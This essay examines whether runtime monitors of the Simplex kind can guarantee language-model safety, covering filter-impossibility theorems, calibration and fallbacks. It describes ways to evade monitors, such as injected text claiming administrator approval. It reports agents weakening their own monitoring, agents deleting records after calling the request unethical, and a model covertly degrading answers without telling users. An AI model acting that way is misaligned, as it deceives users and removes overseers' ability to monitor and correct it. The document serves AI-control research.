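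Part of their argument is out of date. In 2024 they described language models as working by statistical association, with no understanding of the world. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard logic problems are. That result is hard to reconcile with their description. Their conclusion about assurance still holds, because a guard that uses a capable language model may represent the world accurately, but nobody has verified that it does.

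### A user who looks for the monitor's mistakes

Sha's group built Simplex to contain programming errors, but a language model's monitor may also face malicious users who study it for weaknesses. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful text in 10,000. If a faulty model produces 100 harmful texts without regard to the monitor's weaknesses, the chance that any of them gets through is about 1%. But the measured error rate is an average over a test set, and an attacker who finds a text outside that set that the monitor misjudges can use it every time.

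Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same weakness in image classifiers, which can give a completely different answer after a change too small for a person to notice. When they wrote, methods that guaranteed resistance to such changes worked only on relatively simple systems. Text monitors have a further problem because Simplex depends on accurate sensors, and a chatbot's user writes much of the monitor's input.

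Defenders of the design can answer that a monitor proved correct already withstands an opponent. In the braking proof by Slagel and colleagues, the advanced controller may issue any command within its acceleration limit, so the proof covers malicious software as well as broken software. On this view, an opponent succeeds only when the monitor makes mistakes, so the fault lies with the monitor rather than the architecture. Agent-C, for example, applies the same rules to a refund whether a threat or a misunderstanding led the agent to propose it. The reply is convincing for exact rules. It helps little when the monitor is a classifier, because nobody can list a classifier's mistakes in advance, although designers can shield it from some manipulation, as Anthropic did with auto mode.

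Many failures also involve no attack. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, published in July 2026, Yu, Carroll and Bentley separate adversarial failures from structural ones, which arise from the way an agent keeps track of its task. They gave four tasks to seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of the tasks produced failures even though nobody had tried to trick the agents. When asked to delete a patient's record "just for fun", some agents called the request unethical and illegal, then read the database anyway and tried to run code that would remove the record. When asked for the average profit in a spreadsheet, some found the right answer and kept recalculating it until they reached the limit of ten turns.

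Such failures look more like the faults Simplex was meant for, and Yu and colleagues propose a Simplex-style interceptor. It compares what the agent has declared with what it does, keeps its own record of the task, and ends loops. It caught the failures they had recorded without blocking the harmless runs. But they tested it only on logs, so they could not observe what an agent would have tried after being blocked. How to adapt such designs to language agents therefore remains an open question, as they say themselves.

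### Whether a simple monitor can judge a capable model

Engineers trust a Simplex monitor because it is simple enough to verify. This works when checking an output is much easier than producing it, as it is for a sorted list but not for a business plan. Ball, Goldwasser and others, whose theorem is described below, imagine an AI whose complex cost-cutting plan subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. To notice this, a monitor might have to understand the plan about as well as the model that wrote it. A monitor that capable would itself be a large model that nobody can verify, and a weaker one would miss the problem.

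Combining several imperfect monitors does not remove the difficulty. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication naive. No feasible amount of testing can establish the independence, and some situations are hard for every system to interpret. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, the checks on prompts and the checks on answers tended to miss the same examples, which fits this warning.

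The capable model could do the difficult part by attaching a formal argument to its answer, which a small program could then check. Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT, for example, comes with a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this design for language models in general and point out that the checker has to establish the premises as well as the logic. If a model argues that a drug is safe for a patient because the patient has no allergies, the logic may be valid but the allergy record wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect such a checker to provide only limited assurance, except in fields where the premises are themselves mathematical.

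A more modest reply is that a monitor's task is often easier than the model's. Recognising that a text contains instructions for making a toxin takes less skill than writing them. Such a monitor can be small, like OpenAI's topic classifier, but the easier its task, the more harmless text it will flag for a second check.

### A theorem about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, turn the mismatch between a capable model and a weaker monitor into mathematics. Their main theorem is about filters that read prompts. It begins with any source of innocent prompts, provided that the source produces a wide variety of them. The theorem states that there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts, about as fast as the innocent source, with two properties:

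- The adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

A filter could stop every attack by rejecting every prompt, so Ball and colleagues require it to accept innocent prompts with high probability. In Simplex terms, the theorem shows that such a filter cannot be both sound and useful.

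The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to set but takes a long, predetermined amount of computation to solve. Adding processors does not speed this up, because each step needs the result of the one before. A model with enough time can therefore obtain information that remains hidden from a filter that runs for less time.

Other versions of the theorem rule out stronger or different filters. Some rule out every polynomial-time filter, meaning any filter whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Polynomial time is the usual mathematical definition of feasible.

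| What the filter does | Filters ruled out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reads prompts | Those significantly faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Reads prompts, when the attacker and model share a secret key | All polynomial-time filters | One-way functions, easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist |
| Reads prompts, when the attacker uses the model's public key | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption exists |
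| Reads prompts and answers | All polynomial-time filters, even slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Rewrites prompts | Efficient filters limited to certain edits | A hidden watermark can survive those edits |

For their result about filtering answers, Ball and colleagues define harm using a "harmfulness oracle", which represents how the world turns out and can't be consulted by the model or the filter. They prove that for every model, there is a second model of similar speed and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's.

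### Whether the assumptions still hold

Nobody has proved these assumptions, and three developments in late 2026 bear on them.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables n. The new algorithms are subexponential, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than n. The filtering theorems do not assume the hypothesis. Cryptography needs some problems to take longer than any polynomial, and a subexponential running time such as 2^√n still does. The practical effect is also negligible so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than a computer could store.

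In November, Anthropic released results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind a leading family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, reviews these results. Anthropic had found a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, but at present it needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. It had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthened the theory behind them. This is relevant here because Ball and colleagues note that cryptographers can build time-lock puzzles from a version of Learning With Errors, which in its plain form is a problem about unstructured lattices. CIRG also mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation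 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation has had some effect on cryptography.

The third development is harder to assess. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards were unaffected. The detailed proof by Ball and colleagues uses a time-lock puzzle based on RSA, an encryption method that relies on large numbers being hard to factor. Anyone who could factor them quickly could solve the puzzle early. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the research had not broken RSA at the key size used in online finance. This is second-hand evidence about one key size, whereas the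 theorem assumes that the puzzle stays hard as the numbers grow.

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the theorem's co-authors, received the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026) writes that, on present evidence, those foundations are not crumbling (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

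No public result refutes the assumptions, although the RSA puzzle is the least secure of them because a large quantum computer would break it. If an assumption failed, the proof that depends on it would fail too. That would remove one reason for thinking that a working filter is impossible, but it would not provide a filter.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem proves only that some model defeats the filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct behaves in a contrived way, and their proof does not imply that ordinary training produces such a model. They answer that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. This precedent is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it does not show how likely the weakness is in a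 deployed model.

A Simplex guarantee, however, must hold whatever the advanced controller does, so a single model that defeats the monitor refutes it, even if that model is contrived. The theorem therefore counts most strongly against the idea of wrapping an external text filter around an arbitrary untrusted model and proving the combined system safe. It counts less against a company that measures a filter on its own model, because that company is making a weaker claim.

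The theorem also does not cover several of the monitors described so far, because it applies only to filters that have no access to the model's internals when they run. An activation classifier has that access and uses the results of computation the model has already done, so the time-lock argument does not apply to it directly. The classifier may still fail to recognise what the activations represent, but its access to them is a reason to prefer designs such as Anthropic's, where a probe on the activations screens every exchange, over designs that rely on a small external classifier to decide what to examine further.

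The main theorem does not cover a filter whose running time matches the model's. Ball and colleagues reply that such a filter would itself need aligning, and that a developer might as well use it in place of the model. But a long running time does not make a filter as dangerous as the model, because a filter that can only answer yes or no has far fewer ways to cause harm than a model that writes software and sends email.

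The result about answers depends on harm that no efficient procedure can recognise. Instructions for making a poison do not meet this condition, because a person has to be able to read and follow them, and a filter can read them too. The result is more relevant to harms that can occur without anyone understanding them, such as the side effects of a complicated business plan.

The theorem does not affect the soundness of an exact rule on tool calls. A filter may miss a malicious instruction in a prompt, but the rule still requires any resulting refund to go to an approved payment method. The main theorem also does not apply to a service that accepts only a small, fixed set of requests, because it requires a wide variety of innocent prompts among which a malicious one can hide. Both exceptions support Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to build guards for particular applications.

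### Harm assembled from harmless answers

A monitor can fail even if it judges every output correctly. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that someone with the right knowledge could reconstruct a forbidden output from permitted ones. They also argue that no procedure can decide in general whether a text has a forbidden meaning, much as no procedure can decide every question about what a computer program will do. They conclude that developers should treat what they call semantic censorship, which means permitting or forbidding text according to its meaning, as a computer security problem.

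Suppose a secret is one of 1,024 possibilities, and each permitted answer rules out half of those that remain. No single answer reveals the secret, but ten together determine it. A monitor that must leave at least 32 possibilities open could count the answers and stop the model after five. This would give it something like a recoverable state, as in the shopping task.

The count is right only if it starts from what the reader already knew. If the reader had already narrowed the secret to 64 possibilities, five more answers would leave two. The plant again includes facts that the monitor cannot observe, this time the reader's knowledge and other sources. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that a set of models can enable misuse even if each is safe alone, so a company that monitors its own model perfectly may still see only part of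 the misuse.

Glukhov and colleagues developed the idea in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), which measures how much forbidden knowledge a reader can infer from a model's answers. They prove that limiting this leakage makes the model less useful. Students and engineers often need the same facts that others could combine into something harmful, and the monitor cannot withhold those facts only from people who would misuse them.

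The best reply is to monitor the whole project as far as possible. OpenAI's account checks look for patterns across conversations, and many would-be attackers lack the expertise to divide up a dangerous task and reassemble the results. Both facts make misuse harder, but neither sets a firm limit on it. Agents are easier to monitor because rules such as Agent-C's can cover a whole sequence of tool calls. An operator can cap the refunds an agent issues in a day but can't similarly total what a person has learned.

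### Which positions the arguments reach

Two problems affect every position. There is no model of the reader, and harmless parts can combine into something harmful. Learned safety filters need a simulator or a substitute score for harm, and statistical monitors need people to label texts without knowing who will read them. Enforced rules don't need a model of the reader because they apply only to tool calls, but this leaves conversation uncovered, and a series of permitted calls can still add up to a harm that no rule describes.

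The argument that a determined opponent could defeat the monitor applies mainly to learned filters and statistical monitors, because both can misjudge an input chosen to fool them. It is stronger against a learned filter offered with a guarantee, since a single misjudged text invalidates the guarantee. An opponent can get past an exact rule only by using cases the rule omits.

The demand for a simple monitor divides the positions in the same way. A rules engine can remain simple because it does not judge meaning, while classifiers become more capable by becoming too complex for engineers to verify. The filtering theorem has the narrowest scope. It rules out a general guarantee from filters outside the model, but few advocates of statistical monitors claim such a guarantee, and the theorem does not settle what a monitor with access to the model's activations could achieve.

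## What the monitor would have to guarantee

Engineers can guarantee that a Simplex system is safe because they can list everything the guarantee depends on. In the classic design, that includes a verified fallback, which language models lack. Black-Box Simplex, by Mehmood and colleagues, doesn't need a verified fallback because it relies entirely on the monitor and its model of the plant. It is the version most likely to carry over to language models, so its assumptions are a fair test of whether the approach can work for them.

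### The proof behind Black-Box Simplex

The monitor always keeps a plan of commands it has already checked. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, the fallback controller extends it into a full plan, and the monitor simulates the result. The plan passes only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the system stays within its safety limits if it carries out every command in turn and then repeats the last one forever. A plan that passes replaces the stored one. The system then executes the first command of whichever plan is now stored.

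Suppose a car's stored plan is to pull over and stay stopped, and the advanced controller proposes overtaking a lorry. If the fallback controller can plan a safe way to finish overtaking and stop, the monitor accepts the proposal and the car pulls out. If the fallback controller finds no safe continuation at the next step, the car carries out the rest of the plan it stored at the previous step.

The safety theorem has two premises. The system must start with a permanently safe plan, and the monitor must be correct, meaning that it never accepts a plan that is not permanently safe. Every state is then safe, whatever the two controllers output. The proof is by induction:

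1. At the start, the stored plan is permanently safe by assumption.
2. At each step, the monitor either keeps a permanently safe plan or replaces it with another one.
3. After the system executes the first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state, so the argument repeats.

A monitor that rejected every proposal would satisfy this theorem and leave the car parked. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about transparency. It states that the advanced controller's own command runs at every step if three conditions hold:

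- Every command it proposes leads to a state from which some permanently safe plan exists.
- The fallback controller finds such a plan whenever there is one.
- The monitor accepts every permanently safe plan.

The system's safety depends only on the monitor, but all three components affect how useful it is. A poor fallback controller makes the system overcautious but can't make it unsafe.

The main case study used simulated F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The fallback controller was a set of collision-avoidance neural networks, adapted from a system that engineers had mostly analysed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, and the closest any two of the three came was 1,602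 feet. With 15 aircraft, which formed a roundabout pattern that nobody had programmed, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet.

A run with four aircraft illustrates transparency. The networks alone and Black-Box Simplex were both safe, but the networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet and so changed their routes much less.

These results show that a safe system can be made from two unreliable controllers, which is what a developer would want when one language model serves as the backup for another. But the monitor predicted the flights with the same equations that the simulator used to move the aircraft. When Mehmood and colleagues added measurement errors in a separate study of ground robots, the monitor had to check every position a robot might reach, and the range of possible positions grew with each step of the plan.

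### The premises in a chat and for an agent

The proof's premises, together with the practical need to protect the monitor, give five requirements for a language model.

| Requirement | In a chat | For an agent that uses tools |
|---|---|---|
| A known safe starting state | Usually met, since the model has written nothing | Met if no task is already under way |
| A correct monitor | Not met by classifiers | Met by exact rules, for the harms they describe |
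| A model of what follows each output | Not met for the reader | Met for some databases, not for people |
| A safe continuation always available | Silence is available, but may not be safe | Depends on the task |
| A monitor the model cannot alter | Usually met | Met only if the operator separates the two |

An agent's starting state needs more care than a chat's. Doing nothing is a safe first plan for an agent that has just opened a customer's account, but it may be harmful when an agent takes over a half-finished transfer of a hospital's records.

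The correctness requirement is easy to meet if the monitor doesn't have to be useful. A chatbot limited to a list of expert-approved answers would have a correct monitor, but that monitor would block nearly every good answer. A classifier allows far more answers but is known to miss some unsafe ones, and a single miss breaks the induction. If a monitor wrongly accepted one plan in 1,000, the chance that every stored plan had been safe would fall to about half after 700 steps.

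For agents, the operator can sometimes replace prediction with a trial run, such as making a change on a copy of the database and inspecting the result. The theorem requires more than a successful trial, because the plan must remain safe forever and under every possible disturbance. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that monitors such as AgentSpec, Agent-C and ProbGuard guarantee only a single step or a short stretch of a task.

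The fourth requirement also raises the question of when the model may resume. Slagel and colleagues reduce the classic Simplex design to three things that engineers must prove:

- The system starts safe, and either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback can already cope.
- The advanced controller stays safe between checks, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the fallback can still cope.
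- The fallback keeps the system safe from any state in which it takes over.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues) adds a fourth obligation for drones that return control to the advanced controller. The condition for returning control must guarantee that the monitor's condition holds again. In one example, a drone moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft, and its advanced controller resumes only after the two have passed each other by a set distance. When a person lets a paused agent continue, there is usually no comparable measurement.

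The last requirement is isolation. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, a founding paper on program monitors, Schneider (2000) requires that the monitor receive every relevant step of the program and that the program be unable to change the monitor's rules or records. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running unverified controllers on separate hardware. A chatbot that only produces text has no direct way to change its monitor, but a coding agent may have access to the computer its monitor runs on. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

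An isolated monitor also needs an alarm that takes effect. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer that controlled fuel transfer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. A language model's monitor would have the same weakness if its alarm counted only when the agent reported a problem.

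### Policies that a monitor can enforce

Even a correct and isolated monitor can enforce only some policies. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before a violation, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens. Each run must be judged on its own, and any violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps and impossible for later steps to repair.

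A monitor can enforce the policy "Send no messages after reading a confidential file" by halting the system before it sends a message. Halting can't enforce "Every customer who pays eventually receives the goods", because the goods might always still arrive later, and stopping the shop would not deliver them.

A monitor also can't tell from one conversation whether a chatbot is obeying "never reveal the secret," because whether an answer leaks information depends on what the chatbot would have said in other circumstances. Suppose a company's chatbot answers questions about a merger with "I can't comment." This reveals nothing if the chatbot always gives that answer, but it reveals the plan if the chatbot gives it only when a merger is planned. The monitor can enforce a stricter policy, such as a ban on the whole subject, but then it also blocks harmless answers.

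A monitor's power also depends on which events it can prevent. Schneider points out that no monitor can enforce a maximum waiting time by halting a program, because time keeps passing. In supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering, a supervisor can disable some events but not others, and it cannot force any event to happen. It must therefore keep the system out of every state from which an event beyond its control could cause a violation. If a bank may take a $50 fee from an account at any time and the balance must never fall below zero, the supervisor has to block any purchase that would leave less than $50. A chat monitor likewise cannot control what a reader does with dangerous instructions, so it has to stop the instructions themselves.

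A Simplex fallback can do more than a supervisor because it issues commands of its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors with a similar power, which they model as edit automata. These can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by two standards:

- It is sound if everything it lets out obeys the policy.
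- It is transparent if any run that already obeyed the policy keeps its meaning.

This version of transparency lets a monitor alter a good run as long as the result is equivalent to the original. Engineers can define equivalence for many programs, but for text someone has to judge whether a reworded answer still means the same thing.

Editing monitors can enforce some policies that halting monitors can't. One such policy is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An editing monitor can hold the payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then release both. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate which must decide immediately about an irreversible payment cannot enforce this rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may disrupt a run that would have complied. Holding the payment works only if the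 agent can continue without it; an agent that needs the bank's receipt number to write the confirmation would wait forever.

A streaming monitor has this editing power only over text in its buffer that has not yet reached the reader. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) applies the theory of edit automata at that point. It proves that, for a policy that forbids two patterns in a given order, checking each new chunk gives the same verdict as searching all the text so far, so the monitor can hold back the chunk that would complete the pair. This guarantee is exact for a chat, but it covers only patterns of characters, not their meaning.

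Ray's example is an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three policies. It must not exceed a daily limit for each recipient, send anything after the user revokes access, or email personal data to unapproved people. A program can enforce the first two policies exactly, but the third needs a fallible judge to decide what counts as personal data.

Ray also shows that engineers cannot always analyse a monitor's rules. If a rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can decide for every set of rules whether those rules would ever block anything. The problem becomes solvable under tighter restrictions, such as allowing counters only to go up. Spending caps and rate limits fit within these restrictions, so a designer who wants to verify a monitor has good reason to keep its rule language simple.

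### How much testing a low miss rate requires

Where no exact rule exists, the monitor's guarantee can only be a probability, which has to be demonstrated by testing. Suppose a monitor misses each harmful output with probability p. The chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so n trials without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n.

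By this rule, 3,000 trials without a miss support a miss rate below one in 1,000. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no misses, or about 4.7 million with one. Each trial must be a harmful output that the monitor ought to catch, so a company can't reach these numbers by counting its ordinary traffic, because nearly all of it is harmless.

In one published result, all 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode failed. The rule gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate there, which is more than four times the success rate without auto mode.

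The trials must also be independent and representative of real use. Three million prompts generated from 1,000 templates may provide little more evidence than 1,000 prompts would. Strictly speaking, a company that retrains the classifier has a new monitor and must start counting trials again.

Deliberate attacks break the assumption more seriously, because an attacker can reuse any prompt that the monitor misses. The miss rate for that attacker is then close to 100%, even if the monitor passed all of 3 million random trials.

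### When two safeguards can be multiplied

A company usually can't avoid such enormous tests by combining two moderately reliable safeguards and multiplying their failure rates because, as the sceptics pointed out, some cases are hard for every system. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are hard to recognise. Two monitors each miss 1% of the easy requests and 50% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group. Each monitor misses 5.9% of requests overall, and multiplying those rates gives 0.35% as the share that both miss. The actual share is about 2.5%, roughly seven times as high.

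*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a special case in which multiplying probabilities is sound. Its example is the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

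Because the backup is so simple, engineers can make an unusual claim about it, which is that it has no design faults and so will never fail because of one. They can't be certain of this, but they can estimate the probability that the claim is wrong, say one in 100. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The reactor is in danger only if the main system fails on a demand and the backup is imperfect.
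2. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.
3. Whether the backup is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. Once the two probabilities are known, a failure of the main system on one demand gives no information about it.

The probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect) = 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

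Littlewood and Rushby add another 10⁻⁵ for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a mistake in the safety requirements, for a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. They think random testing can feasibly establish failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴, so their argument supports a claim that testing alone could hardly establish.

The bound doesn't help when the backup is a classifier known to make mistakes. A single observed failure proves the backup imperfect, so the probability of imperfection becomes 1 and the bound returns to the main system's own failure probability of 10⁻³. The classifier may still catch many of the main system's failures, but only testing the two together can show how many. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, who extended this work, likewise multiply the two probabilities only when one system is simple enough that it might be perfect.

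An exact rule on an agent's actions is a better candidate. Suppose a classifier misses 17% of improper refunds, and engineers put the chance of any flaw in a separate refund rule at one in 100. The chance that an improper refund gets past both is then at most 0.17%. An attacker who can always fool the classifier raises that limit to 1%. But a rule is perfect in this sense only if it lets no dangerous case through, so the gift card rule with the missing ownership check would count as imperfect even if its code were proven to match its specification.

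### Calibrated thresholds

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that turns a classifier's scores into a threshold with a stated error rate. It needs labelled examples from the conditions in which the monitor will work. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to answers as a model writes them. A separate model scores the unfinished answer for safety after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. To keep the miss rate at or below a target ε, they choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

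(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of unsafe examples and m is the number that the monitor would miss. With 999 unsafe examples and a target of 1%, the threshold may miss at most nine. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples that a company might have drawn. A stricter version holds for all but a chosen small share of those sets, but it usually needs more data.

Calibration still requires large samples. Even if the monitor misses nothing, the formula requires at least 99 unsafe examples for a target of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million. With too few examples, only a threshold that blocks everything qualifies.

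Ray ran into this problem when calibrating 23 models as judges of instructions to an agent. At a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything because the calibration sample was too small. The formula needs at least 19 violations for that target, but the data contained only 35 and Ray calibrated on half of them at a time. At a target of 10%, one of the judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

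Sequential tests instead weigh the whole history of scores. Schirmer and colleagues compared their thresholds with one such test, the e-valuator. It estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 if α is 5%. If the ratio is accurate, a successful run then has at most a 5% chance of triggering the alarm, however long it lasts.

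On mathematics problems, the e-valuator caught more wrong answers than the simple threshold, but much later. The threshold typically raised its alarm about halfway through. A more basic drawback for a Simplex monitor is that the e-valuator limits only false alarms, while soundness depends on misses. Schirmer and colleagues know of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a miss rate.

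Neither method can make up for poor scores. The monitors caught nearly all harmful answers in one dataset when they used a scoring model trained to detect harm token by token, but fewer than 80% in red-teaming conversations when they used LlamaGuard's scores.

The denominator of the guaranteed rate also matters. *CORA* (2026), a system for agents that operate mobile phones, limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. If only 1% of an agent's proposals are harmful, a monitor that approves everything meets a 1% limit. Schirmer and colleagues calculate their miss rate over unsafe answers only, so a monitor can't meet a limit on it merely because harm is rare.

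An average can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose an agent fills in 900 harmless-looking memo fields and 100 payee fields, and the monitor lets through violations in 1% of the memos and 41% of the payees. The overall rate is 5%, although the payments are poorly protected. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) instead gives each type of field its own threshold and risk limit. Each type then needs enough examples, so the method pools high-risk types that have too few.

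### When usage changes

All these thresholds assume that future cases resemble the calibration examples closely enough that the order of the combined cases would carry no information, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) states its guarantee under a stronger condition, that the calibration examples are independent draws from one source. A new model, a new group of customers or a newly published jailbreak can violate either condition. If that happens, the software will keep applying the old threshold, and nothing in the calculation will show that the guarantee no longer holds.

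Ray measured how much a small manipulation can do. Adding 16 tokens which suggested that an administrator had approved the request raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. Ray also proves a bound for this situation. If calibration limits the risk of an unsafe episode to δ, and an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at each of H steps, then

P(unsafe episode) ≤ δ + Hη

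For a ten-step task with δ at 5% and η at 1 percentage point, the bound is 15%. With η at 20 points, the bound is over 200%, so it guarantees nothing. A designer can compensate by calibrating more strictly, but this requires a proven upper limit on η, which testing can't provide because it can't rule out a worse attack than the ones it finds.

The monitor's interventions also change how the agent behaves. After a block, one agent may stop while another tries a different harmful action, and records made without the monitor can't show which will happen. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a gate that blocked relatively few calls. In 29 tasks an attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 22 it succeeded only with it, so the gate prevented some attacks but led to nearly as many others. A threshold calibrated on an unmonitored agent's records may therefore be wrong once the monitor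 is running.

Some methods allow for change by adjusting the monitor as results come in. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses one called conformal decision theory, which makes a system more cautious after losses and less cautious after a run without them. It controls the long-run average loss without assuming that the future resembles the past. To apply it, an operator has to find out promptly which approved actions caused harm. This is realistic for mistaken refunds, which the shop can count at the end of the day and repay. The method doesn't suit an answer that helps someone make a weapon, because the operator may never learn of the harm, and tightening the threshold afterwards would not undo it.

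## Whether a language model has a safe fallback

Even a monitor that never missed a hazard would need something safe to switch to. In the Boeing 777, the fallback is the older 747's control laws, and engineers know which flight conditions those laws can handle. When a monitor interrupts a language model, the system can refuse, try again, soften the answer, switch to a weaker model, stop or undo the task, or call a person. Nobody has verified any of these fallbacks the way engineers verify a flight controller, so we need some other reason to trust each one.

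### Refusing or cutting off

If the system refuses before the model writes anything, the response contains no harmful text, and no test is needed to confirm that. Cutting an answer off partway protects less, because the reader keeps whatever has already appeared.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, covers the second case. The stream ends with a code that marks the response as a refusal. The developer's program must then remove or rephrase the request that triggered the refusal, or the refusals will continue. The code arrives inside a successful response, so a program that checks only for errors could treat a partial answer as complete.

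Silence is safe only if the user is no worse off without an answer. Suppose someone has mixed two cleaning products and asks what gas is forming and what to do. If the monitor misclassifies this as a question about making poison gas and blocks the answer, the user doesn't get the advice to leave the room. Stopping partway through an answer can be worse than refusing, because someone following instructions for neutralising a chemical spill may have already carried out the first step when the text stops.

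### Going back and writing again

The software can also return to an earlier point in the text and let the model continue differently. Agent-C does this with blocked tool calls. Retrying works well there because the rules are exact, so a retry cannot get past them by luck.

When the monitor is a classifier, each new draft is another chance for it to pass something harmful. Suppose 90% of a model's drafts for some request are harmful, and the monitor passes 5% of the harmful drafts and all the harmless ones. If the software refuses after the first block, the reader gets a harmful answer 4.5% of the time. This rises to about 8% if the software allows a second draft, and to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.10), or 31%, if it keeps generating drafts until one passes. Regeneration therefore suits requests that the model usually answers well, but is dangerous when nearly every draft is harmful.

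According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, re-sending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal, because the text that triggered the classifier is still there.

### Steering towards a safer answer

OpenAI trains its models to take a middle course between full help and refusal by giving the most helpful answer that the safety policy allows, which it calls safe completion. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that refusal training works badly when the user's intent is unclear, especially in biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be harmless and a detailed one dangerous. OpenAI found that GPT-5's reasoning model was safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model given refusal training, and that its remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training for a coding model, which leaves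 out the riskiest details of attack techniques but answers the rest of the question.

Safe completion is vulnerable as a Simplex fallback because the unverified model writes the safer answer itself. A jailbreak that distorts the model's judgement also disables the fallback. Steering the activations from outside reduces this dependence on the model, but Karnik and Bansal's experiments showed that it can turn a sensible answer into a strange one.

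Steering can also do harm when the user doesn't know about it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had a hidden safeguard against helping to build advanced language models. According to its system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would not switch to another model for these requests but would become less effective, without any sign to the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). An affected engineer could have built a system on deliberately weakened advice, believing it was the model's best. After protests, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Willison reports that flagged requests would now go openly to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

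### How Anthropic switches to a weaker model

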